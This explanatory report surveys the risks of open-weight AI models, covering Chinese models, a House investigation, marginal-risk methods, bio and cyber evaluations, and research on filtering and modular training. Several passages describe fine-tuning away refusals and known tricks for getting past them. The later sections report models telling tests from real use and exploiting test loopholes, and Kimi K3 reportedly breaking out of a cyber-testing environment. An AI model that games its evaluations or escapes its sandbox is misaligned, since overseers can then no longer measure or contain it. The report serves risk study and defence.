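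Chinese scholars have suggested where to draw lines. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file details with regulators.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

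Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. None of this was law by August, but the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

Events since then suggest that Beijing has a high threshold for blocking a release. In August, Webster asked whether Beijing would accept the release of a model with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. If that is right, Beijing has already allowed the release of such a model. It might still block the next one, and American companies that rely on Chinese models would then have to keep using the versions they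 had.

### The House committees' investigation

Two House committees had been investigating that reliance since April. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the China committee and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security committee, published the findings on 20 November, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) introduces them. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

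Their evidence on adoption is good. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since many people download a model only to try it, but the company records show use in real products. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot AI model, which the public learned only when an outside developer recognised it. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families enough to spend at least $5,000 running each. Airbnb, however,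 said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. But while DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, it said it could abandon most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

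The chairmen argue more convincingly that models are hard to trace. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other businesses buy, as the Composer 2 case shows. The chairmen also expect prices to rise. New Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. These changes would do more harm to companies that want the next version than to those content with the one they have.

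The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Ordinary coding tests would miss this flaw because they wouldn't mention those subjects. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw, which could also be a side effect of training the models to avoid those subjects.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to build up American open-weight models by lending developers federal computing power and using the resulting models itself (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). They also recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Chinese models would be barred from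 federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced that the government had already banned DeepSeek from the systems of all federal civilian agencies in October. In November, officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage it without a ban that might anger Beijing or industry.

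### Chinese origin and open weights are different problems

The chairmen's findings combine risks that depend on who made a model with risks that arise because anyone can download it. Some of their remedies address only one kind.

| Worry | Chinese origin | Open weights | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data reaches China | A cause if a Chinese company runs the model | Let a business avoid this by running the model itself | Servers at home |
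| Biased answers or flawed code on some subjects | A cause, though any developer could train in such faults | Make the model easier to examine | Testing, or a model with published training data |
| Criminals remove the safeguards and use the model to hack | Makes little difference | The main cause | Not publishing models with dangerous abilities |
| The supplier withholds new versions | Adds the risk that Beijing orders it | Let users keep the version they have | Being able to switch models |
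| Buyers don't know which model is in a product | Explains why buyers want to know | Make renaming easy | A duty to disclose |

Airbnb runs the open model Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially lowers the chance of users' data going straight to China. An American customer of a closed Chinese service would not have this protection.

Relying on an American supplier does not guarantee access either. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, after a dispute with the White House over a security flaw. A business with a downloaded model, Chinese or American, could have kept working through the outage.

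The hacking risk is the hardest one to reconcile with the chairmen's remedy, an American open-weight model that can compete. They warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars, and they describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the American model were equally good at hacking, attackers and the Chinese army could strip its safeguards too. Building it would give American companies a supplier they trust more, but it would not make the banks safer. The chairmen could answer that another such model would add little risk because attackers already have Zhipu's, but that would no longer hold once the American model was clearly better.

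### The September bill

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, would make part of this programme law. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), announced on 1 September that a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee had passed it and sent it to the full committee, the latest reported step. Even the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer were moving slowly, and Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

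The bill would have the Commerce Department find out what stops people from adopting American open models and work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers. The department would also publish an assessment of whether models from foreign adversaries threaten Americans' data, censor content, have weak safeguards or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would then compare those models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capability and performance.

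As Evans describes it, the risk assessment covers only foreign models. If an American open model gave the same help with a biological weapon, that ability would count as a strength in the comparison. Evans's description also leaves unclear how the bill would treat a case like Composer 2. The bill promotes open models developed by Americans and excludes those developed by adversary nations or the companies they control, but an American open model built on Kimi would have developers in both the United States and China.

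### Do positions follow business models?

Each side accuses the other of presenting its commercial interests as principle. Critics of Anthropic suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to benefit themselves. A rule that kept powerful models closed would help companies that sell closed models. Axios reported that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights.

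Open models benefit companies that sell or rent the hardware to run them. Every popular open model creates demand for chips, whoever trained it, so Nvidia gains even when the model is Chinese. AMD, Intel, Dell and the cloud company CoreWeave have similar reasons to sign the letter. They would also gain from its request for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, because someone would have to buy or rent the machines. Suspicion of regulatory capture should therefore apply to them as much as to Anthropic.

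Buyers of AI have an interest too. DoorDash signed the letter while the House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models. Coinbase also signed, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had been publicly praising Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a report quoted on Slashdot.

The explanation gets weaker for companies with interests on both sides. Microsoft rents out computing power and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Amazon also rents out computing power and has invested heavily in Anthropic. Google sells closed models, cloud services and access to its own chips. For any of the three, one line of business could explain signing the letter and another could explain refusing.

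Business models don't explain how the closed laboratories responded to the letter, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models, and only Anthropic refused to sign. OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing, so their signatures don't prove that they welcome open competitors. But something besides the business model must explain Anthropic's refusal. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed would cover closed models too. Anthropic could afford testing more easily than a start-up could, which gives critics some reason for suspicion. Yet Anthropic also lost access to its own best models for weeks after a dispute with the government, so it has reason to know that closer oversight can hurt the company that asks for it. Business models don't explain EleutherAI's position either, since it has no closed model or chips to sell and was defending open release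 five years before the letter.

Meta offers something closer to a test, because its position has changed. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open-source AI alongside a new Llama model. He wrote that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not rely on selling access to models for revenue, and that it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later, after spending heavily on hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In July 2026 Meta was among the first to sign the industry letter, and by November its Muse Glimmer was one of the few American open-weight models that Reuters named.

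Lambert had warned in 2024 that Meta might stop publishing its models when doing so no longer benefited the company. Zuckerberg's caution the next year fits that warning, but it also fits the reason he gave, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. A company that expects its next model to be more valuable and more dangerous has two reasons to keep it closed, and outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which one mattered.

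## How much danger does a release add?

The danger of releasing a model depends partly on what attackers could do without it. A fraudster who wants convincing emails can already search the web for templates, download an older open model or open an account with a closed service. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't observe both what happens after a release and what would have happened without it.

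### Six steps, tried on two threats

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Its 25 authors included Stella Biderman, people from Hugging Face, Meta and the Open Source Initiative, and many academics. They applied the steps to two threats and reached opposite conclusions.

| Step | Finding security flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
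|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to governments, search for flaws to attack | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that already exists | Skilled attackers already use automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one chat bot had produced over 100,000 images |
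| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay people to report flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The authors knew of no attackers who had used open models successfully for this | Open models made it much easier to fake images of a chosen person, and people had suffered real harm |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition | Defenders can use models too, and know their own systems better | Defence is hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
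| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People keep misusing models that are already public |
| Verdict in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The image generators were not the most powerful AI of their day, but they added more harm because older tools took more skill to use and victims had few defences. The low rating for hacking applies to the models of early 2024 and would change if better models helped attackers more than defenders.

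Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six of them incomplete. In one of the six, Seger and colleagues discussed hacking without describing how common such attacks already were or comparing open models with the web or with closed models. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study could still be right. If nobody has made the comparison, the marginal risk is unknown and could be high or low.

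They admitted that the steps don't settle whether to publish a model. The steps don't compare the added danger with the benefits of release, and they can't account for threats nobody has thought of. They also cover only deliberate misuse, so they don't address many safety advocates' main fear, that an AI will escape human control.

### One release in invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into small companies' computers, each using one main tool. Those who use a closed AI service have found ways around its filters. Then a developer publishes a new open model, and 400 of the 1,000 switch to it.

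| Invented figures | Chance of success | Attackers before | Break-ins before | Attackers after | Break-ins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 500 | 10 | 400 | 8 |
| Older open model | 4% | 300 | 12 | 100 | 4 |
| Closed service | 6% | 200 | 12 | 100 | 6 |
| New open model | 7% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 28 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 34 | 1,000 | 46 |

The 400 attackers use the new model in 28 break-ins, all of which would appear in a list of incidents involving it. But they would have managed 16 break-ins with their old tools, so the release adds only 12. A study that compared the new model with web search alone would overstate the addition as 20, because 300 of the 400 already had better tools than web search.

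A release may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. If 100 newcomers use the model with the same success rate, they add seven break-ins, for a total of 53. Defenders can also use the model, but they would have to prevent about 36% of those break-ins to bring the total back to 34.

The added danger from rare catastrophes has to be calculated differently. Suppose a release doubles the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That adds an average of 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would notice a difference.

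### When small additions accumulate

With web search alone, the 1,000 attackers would have managed 20 break-ins. Earlier models had raised that number to 34, and the new one raised it to 46, not counting the newcomers. The next developer will measure from 46 and can truthfully report another modest increase. If ten releases in a row each raised the danger by 10%, it would reach about 2.6 times its original level.

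Bengio and colleagues raise this problem in the *International AI Safety Report*. They describe marginal risk as one way to assess a release but warn that increases that look acceptable can "compound over time into substantial increases in total risk". The report's writing group included Kapoor and Bommasani, the framework's lead authors, and Seger, one of the people they had criticised.

A developer deciding whether to release one model needs to compare it with the tools people have that day, not those of an earlier date, because withholding a model that adds nothing to what is already public makes nobody safer. A government writing rules for every developer can affect a whole series of releases, so it also needs to know how much danger the series adds. Measuring every release against a fixed date, say the start of 2023, would show that total.

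Another choice is whether to count closed models among the tools attackers already have. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would set how strictly an open model is checked by comparing it with the most capable closed models, and would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass them. This approach could miss a large increase in danger. If a closed service's filters keep most attackers from using its hacking abilities, a slightly weaker open model would still give them abilities they lacked.

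### The 2023 pandemic experiment

The best-known early experiment on open models and biological weapons left out a basic comparison. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gathered 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus and were open about their purpose. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, and they estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

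Participants questioned Meta's own version of the largest Llama 2 model and a second version that no longer had its trained refusals and that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material the models mentioned.

Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer. Within one to three hours, several participants had learned that someone with suitable laboratory skills could feasibly obtain the virus. None gathered all the information they needed, though one came very close. All but one found the altered version much more helpful, though it also made things up, which wasted a lot of time. The extra training on virology papers made no appreciable difference.

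Gopal and colleagues were mainly interested in future models. They used Meta's version to represent a later model that refuses almost every harmful request, and the altered version to represent that model after someone removed its refusals. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

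The experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it could show that the altered model was more helpful than the one that refused, but not that either was more helpful than a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues faulted the paper for this and for not considering how a lone attacker might proceed without a model. They pointed to two studies from early 2024 that made the comparison and found that language models did not significantly increase access to the necessary information. They also doubted that information was the main obstacle, since an attacker still has to do the laboratory work.

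*Propaganda or Science* examined every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for banning powerful open models, and argued that the evidence at the time was weak. The best evidence it found was Anthropic's statements, which relied on data nobody outside the company could see. It argued that the rest came down to a single experiment without a control group.

These criticisms undermine any claim that Llama 2 made biological attacks easier. They weaken the forecast less, because it depends on how much models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests did not demonstrate this danger, but the companies were no longer willing to rely on the reassuring results from older models.

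### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explained that other developers had usually reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would alter the model first. They assumed an attacker with technical experts, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

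The researchers trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to answer two questions:

- Could an attacker raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability? In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.
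- Would publishing the model significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat the company's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High capability, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3–5 points higher than a DeepSeek R1 model with web browsing. The altered model was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The version trained for hacking scored below o3.

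OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well, or nearly as well, as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This was a much better study of marginal risk than the 2023 experiment, because it tested the model an attacker might build and compared it with named alternatives. It probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the rival open models, because those models did not receive the same harmful training and could have done better with it. But it used a version of o3 with its refusals removed to represent what attackers could get from a closed service. If OpenAI's safeguards kept most attackers from getting that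 much help, gpt-oss gave them more than this comparison suggests.

All the biology tests were in question-and-answer form, so they could not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is also a clear example of the accumulation that Bengio and colleagues describe. OpenAI could call the added danger small partly because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had already published strong models, and the next developer can cite gpt-oss to make the same argument.

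### Biology and hacking tests in 2026

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Mowshowitz found it worrying that nobody ran standard tests of biological danger on open models. The closest substitute he had was K3's score on GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgement on long, ambiguous problems in computational biology. K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on it, and no earlier open model had come close.

That score is a large advance over earlier open models in a skill that medical researchers also need, but it doesn't measure how much more a would-be attacker could do with the model. A comparison with the best closed models was incomplete because Anthropic's Fable refused most of the questions and nobody had tested Mythos.

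Attackers with biological training also have more specialised tools. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most biological design tools (AI programs built for narrow tasks in biology) are open source and lack guardrails. A general model may add little for an expert who already uses these tools, but it could help a novice much more if it can choose the tools, run them and explain the results in plain language. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to do this before long.

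The evidence on hacking is better, because governments have tested open and closed models on the same tasks. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the analysis of K3 that Webster cited. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured whether each model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. An attacker who could get past a closed service's safeguards would therefore have gained little from K3.

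Three months later Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training. On the company's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the Kimi model it replaced, so releasing it added danger, though less than releasing a version without the precautions would have.

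The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that standard, it could still publish an open model that matches the best closed one.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December, AISI announced that the model was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Anthropic had more capable models by then and that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

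On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one attempt could easily be chance. It matters more that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that anyone could now download it. An attacker without access to Mythos gained much more from this release than one who already had it.

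K3.1 Pro may still have added less danger than its test results suggest. Attackers already had Zhipu's September model, which reportedly rivalled the earlier Mythos Preview, so any estimate of what Moonshot AI's release added would have to use that model as the baseline. Comparing K3.1 Pro directly with closed frontier models omits this baseline, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

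### What records of misuse can show

The best-documented harm from open models involves sexual images. One of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed found that websites distributing sexual images of people without their consent had tens of millions of visitors, and that open models were driving the growth of services that make such images. Another study examined forums where people share child sexual abuse material. In 2023, less than 1% of that material was photorealistic computer-generated images, but most of the computer-generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model. The study also described how such images burden police and moderators, who have to pick out pictures of real children in danger.

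Hackers and fraudsters have used closed models as well as open ones. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups have used AI tools in cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords, and code that exploits software flaws. The House chairmen described the breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used an open model from DeepSeek.

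Counting these cases would not show which kind of model adds more danger. When people run an open model on their own machines, its developer can't log what they do, so misuse is easier to miss unless the output circulates, as abusive images do. A confirmed case also shows only that an attacker used a model. The attack might have happened without it, as some of the 28 break-ins in the invented example would have.

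Bengio and colleagues conclude from the evidence as a whole that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should evaluate the risks before publishing weights, including with tests that account for attackers altering the model.

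They don't give a figure for how much danger open models have added so far. They say the effect of a release on later harm is complex and depends on circumstances, and they leave open who should be accountable when somebody modifies a model to do harm. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Even a developer that carefully compares its model with every existing tool could underestimate what the model can do.

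### The Kimi K3 forecasts

Mowshowitz made his forecasts in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI published K3's weights. He gave a roughly 10% chance of regret and a 2% chance of a rather serious mistake, but thought the most likely outcome was a modest increase in ordinary kinds of trouble. He thought "widespread societal chaos" almost certainly would not follow. David Manheim, whom he quoted, thought the model would very likely enable huge problems, though not quickly.

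More than four months after the release, the chaos both men thought unlikely had not happened, but this tests only the easiest part of the forecast. Mowshowitz did not say how much damage would be reason for regret, or by when, so two people could judge his forecast differently based on the same events.

Even if everyone agreed that nobody had cause for regret, that would be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Mowshowitz's forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who had put the chance of regret at 1% would have given it 99%. The result would favour the more relaxed forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

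Mowshowitz made his forecast before the British and American test, when he thought K3 might be about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test, K3 was far behind the best American models, so serious cyberattacks with it were less likely than he had reason to believe. In August, researchers said that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), but American companies' models had done the same. Attackers looking for an open model have also had K3.1 Pro since November, so K3 now adds less danger than it did at first.

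In July, Lambert forecast that even an open-weight Mythos, a stronger model, would do relatively minor harm. He called this "a somewhat challenging opinion to hold" in Interconnects, partly because there were so few public evaluations of hacking ability.

Nobody published Mythos, so nobody can test that forecast directly. K3.1 Pro provides the closest test, but AISI found that it matched Mythos 5 only on simulated networks, and defenders had four more months to prepare than a July release would have given them. Mowshowitz had hoped people would use such a delay to prepare. If little harm follows, Lambert may have been right about Mythos, or the preparations may have worked.

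By 8 December the weights of K3.1 Pro had been public for about five weeks. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. A first month without reported attacks would fit both Lambert's view and the early stages of a campaign that nobody has noticed yet.

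## Can safeguards survive release?

Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, an approach that could narrow the dispute over open release. Safety advocates object to open release largely because whoever downloads a model can eventually use every ability in it. If a developer could publish a model that was good at medicine and programming but had never learned anything useful about making a pathogen, clinics, start-ups and researchers would have the weights, and a would-be attacker would gain much less from them.

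Amodei allowed for this possibility in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He thought tests should show whether developers can reduce the added risk of open models, and he mentioned recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to do it. Even if that approach worked, people who fear that an AI will pursue its own aims would still worry about a model that knew no virology. It also would not satisfy Howard, who wanted the public to have the full model, not an edited one.

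### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually add refusals near the end of training, when the model already has the harmful knowledge, so people who have the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.

Researchers have tried to make this late training harder to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best lasted around several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once. Longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

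Government testers have also checked how well refusals work before anyone removes them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though the test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

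The American models ran these safeguard tests with their companies' external filters on. Those filters would not carry over if the weights were released, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between a closed service and a downloaded model.

NIST reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards also had not stopped it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Attackers who wanted this kind of help from GLM-5.2 or K3 did not need to remove any safeguards first.

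### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead avoid teaching the model the dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. Most of the team came from EleutherAI and Britain's AISI. The original idea came from Stella Biderman, one of the earliest defenders of open release, who was now working with a government safety institute.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team first removed documents about dual-use biology, knowledge that is useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. Software searched every document for terms that an AI model had collected from about 24,000 texts on the subject. More than 91% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight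 into the training set. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder one used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. But always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could get right from the answers alone. In a second version, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

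O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. A clinic would also want to know whether filtering made the model worse at ordinary biology, because the filter removed many harmless documents along with the risky ones.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added late in training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not give them the knowledge either, which matters because legitimate businesses often fine-tune models.

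The researchers admitted that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They thought finding good training material would be harder. The biology texts they used came from a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

That could stop a lone amateur from doing the work. But as Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, point out in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a skilled team can alter a model once and post the result for everyone else to download.

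Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with an AI model's help, and the filtered models answered them well when given a summary of a scientific paper that contained each answer. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself, though the researchers noted that a person could use the same tool without the model. Casper and colleagues suggested that a model that knows no virology may search badly, since human experts search their own field better than novices do, but they knew of no one who had tested this on large models. A second defence made it harder for models to use supplied information, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplied information with further training.

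The models in this experiment were small by the standards of 2026, when Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and they could not use tools or hold a conversation. Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests in which fine-tuning sometimes quickly restored excluded knowledge to AI models built for biology. These models work with biological sequences, sometimes alongside prose, and they may learn much of the excluded knowledge from similar sequences that the filter leaves in.

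Companies are using the method anyway. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, developers used the non-profit's lists of dangerous biology topics when designing several frontier models.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering virology out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A company could train one model with the virology and another without it, but few could afford to train a frontier model twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. This is the AE Studio and Anthropic research that Amodei mentioned.

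The researchers gave the model a small set of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the training text was about virology, the model used its general weights and the virology module together to predict the next word. Training on this text always updated the module but updated the general weights only some of the time, so the specialised knowledge collected mostly in the module. On ordinary text, the researchers sometimes switched on a module at random so that the model would learn to work with or without it. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for vetted laboratories.

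The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. It learned from web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The training data also included small amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared each version of the model with an ordinary model trained on all of this data. A score of 1 on a subject meant that the version predicted text on it as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 meant that it matched the ordinary model halfway through training.

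The modular model scored close to 1 on general text. With a module deleted, it did about as badly on that module's subject as a model never trained on the material.

A model that does about as badly on a subject as one never trained on it can still have some ability in it. In an earlier experiment on children's stories, a model without the module for one kind of story scored 0.61 on it, and a model that had never read such stories scored 0.65. Much of what helps to predict one story helps with any other. Roland and colleagues repeated the test on virology with models of up to five billion weights, and the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size. But they acknowledge that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. An attacker cares about that absolute ability, not about how the model compares with an unpublished version.

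Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. This was a much weaker test of resistance than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used roughly 600 times as many tokens. The deletion held up about as well as filtering did. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect a more determined one to recover part of the ability.

The one clear advantage of modules over filtering was that they handled missing labels better. Nobody labels the whole internet by subject, so the researchers removed the labels from half their training data. The score on deleted subjects (lower is better) was then 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering had let the unlabelled virology through as ordinary text.

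Nobody has yet shown that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader asked in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* whether deleting knowledge would still help once models could work it out again themselves. The method also relies on somebody deciding who gets the complete model, the arrangement Howard objected to.

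### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model cannot infer the details of a laboratory procedure from novels and news reports. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

Hacking depends partly on specialised facts, but also on reading code closely and working out how a program might fail. Programmers need the same skills to find and fix their own mistakes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of security knowledge, which people can use to patch a flaw or to exploit it. A filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would leave a model that few software companies would want. Casper and colleagues list how to separate attack from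 defence among the open questions.

The modular experiment included a cybersecurity module but does not answer this question. The researchers trained that module on research papers about security and kept ordinary code in the general training data. They then measured how well the model predicted the text of security papers, but did not test whether deleting the module made the model worse at breaking into a computer.

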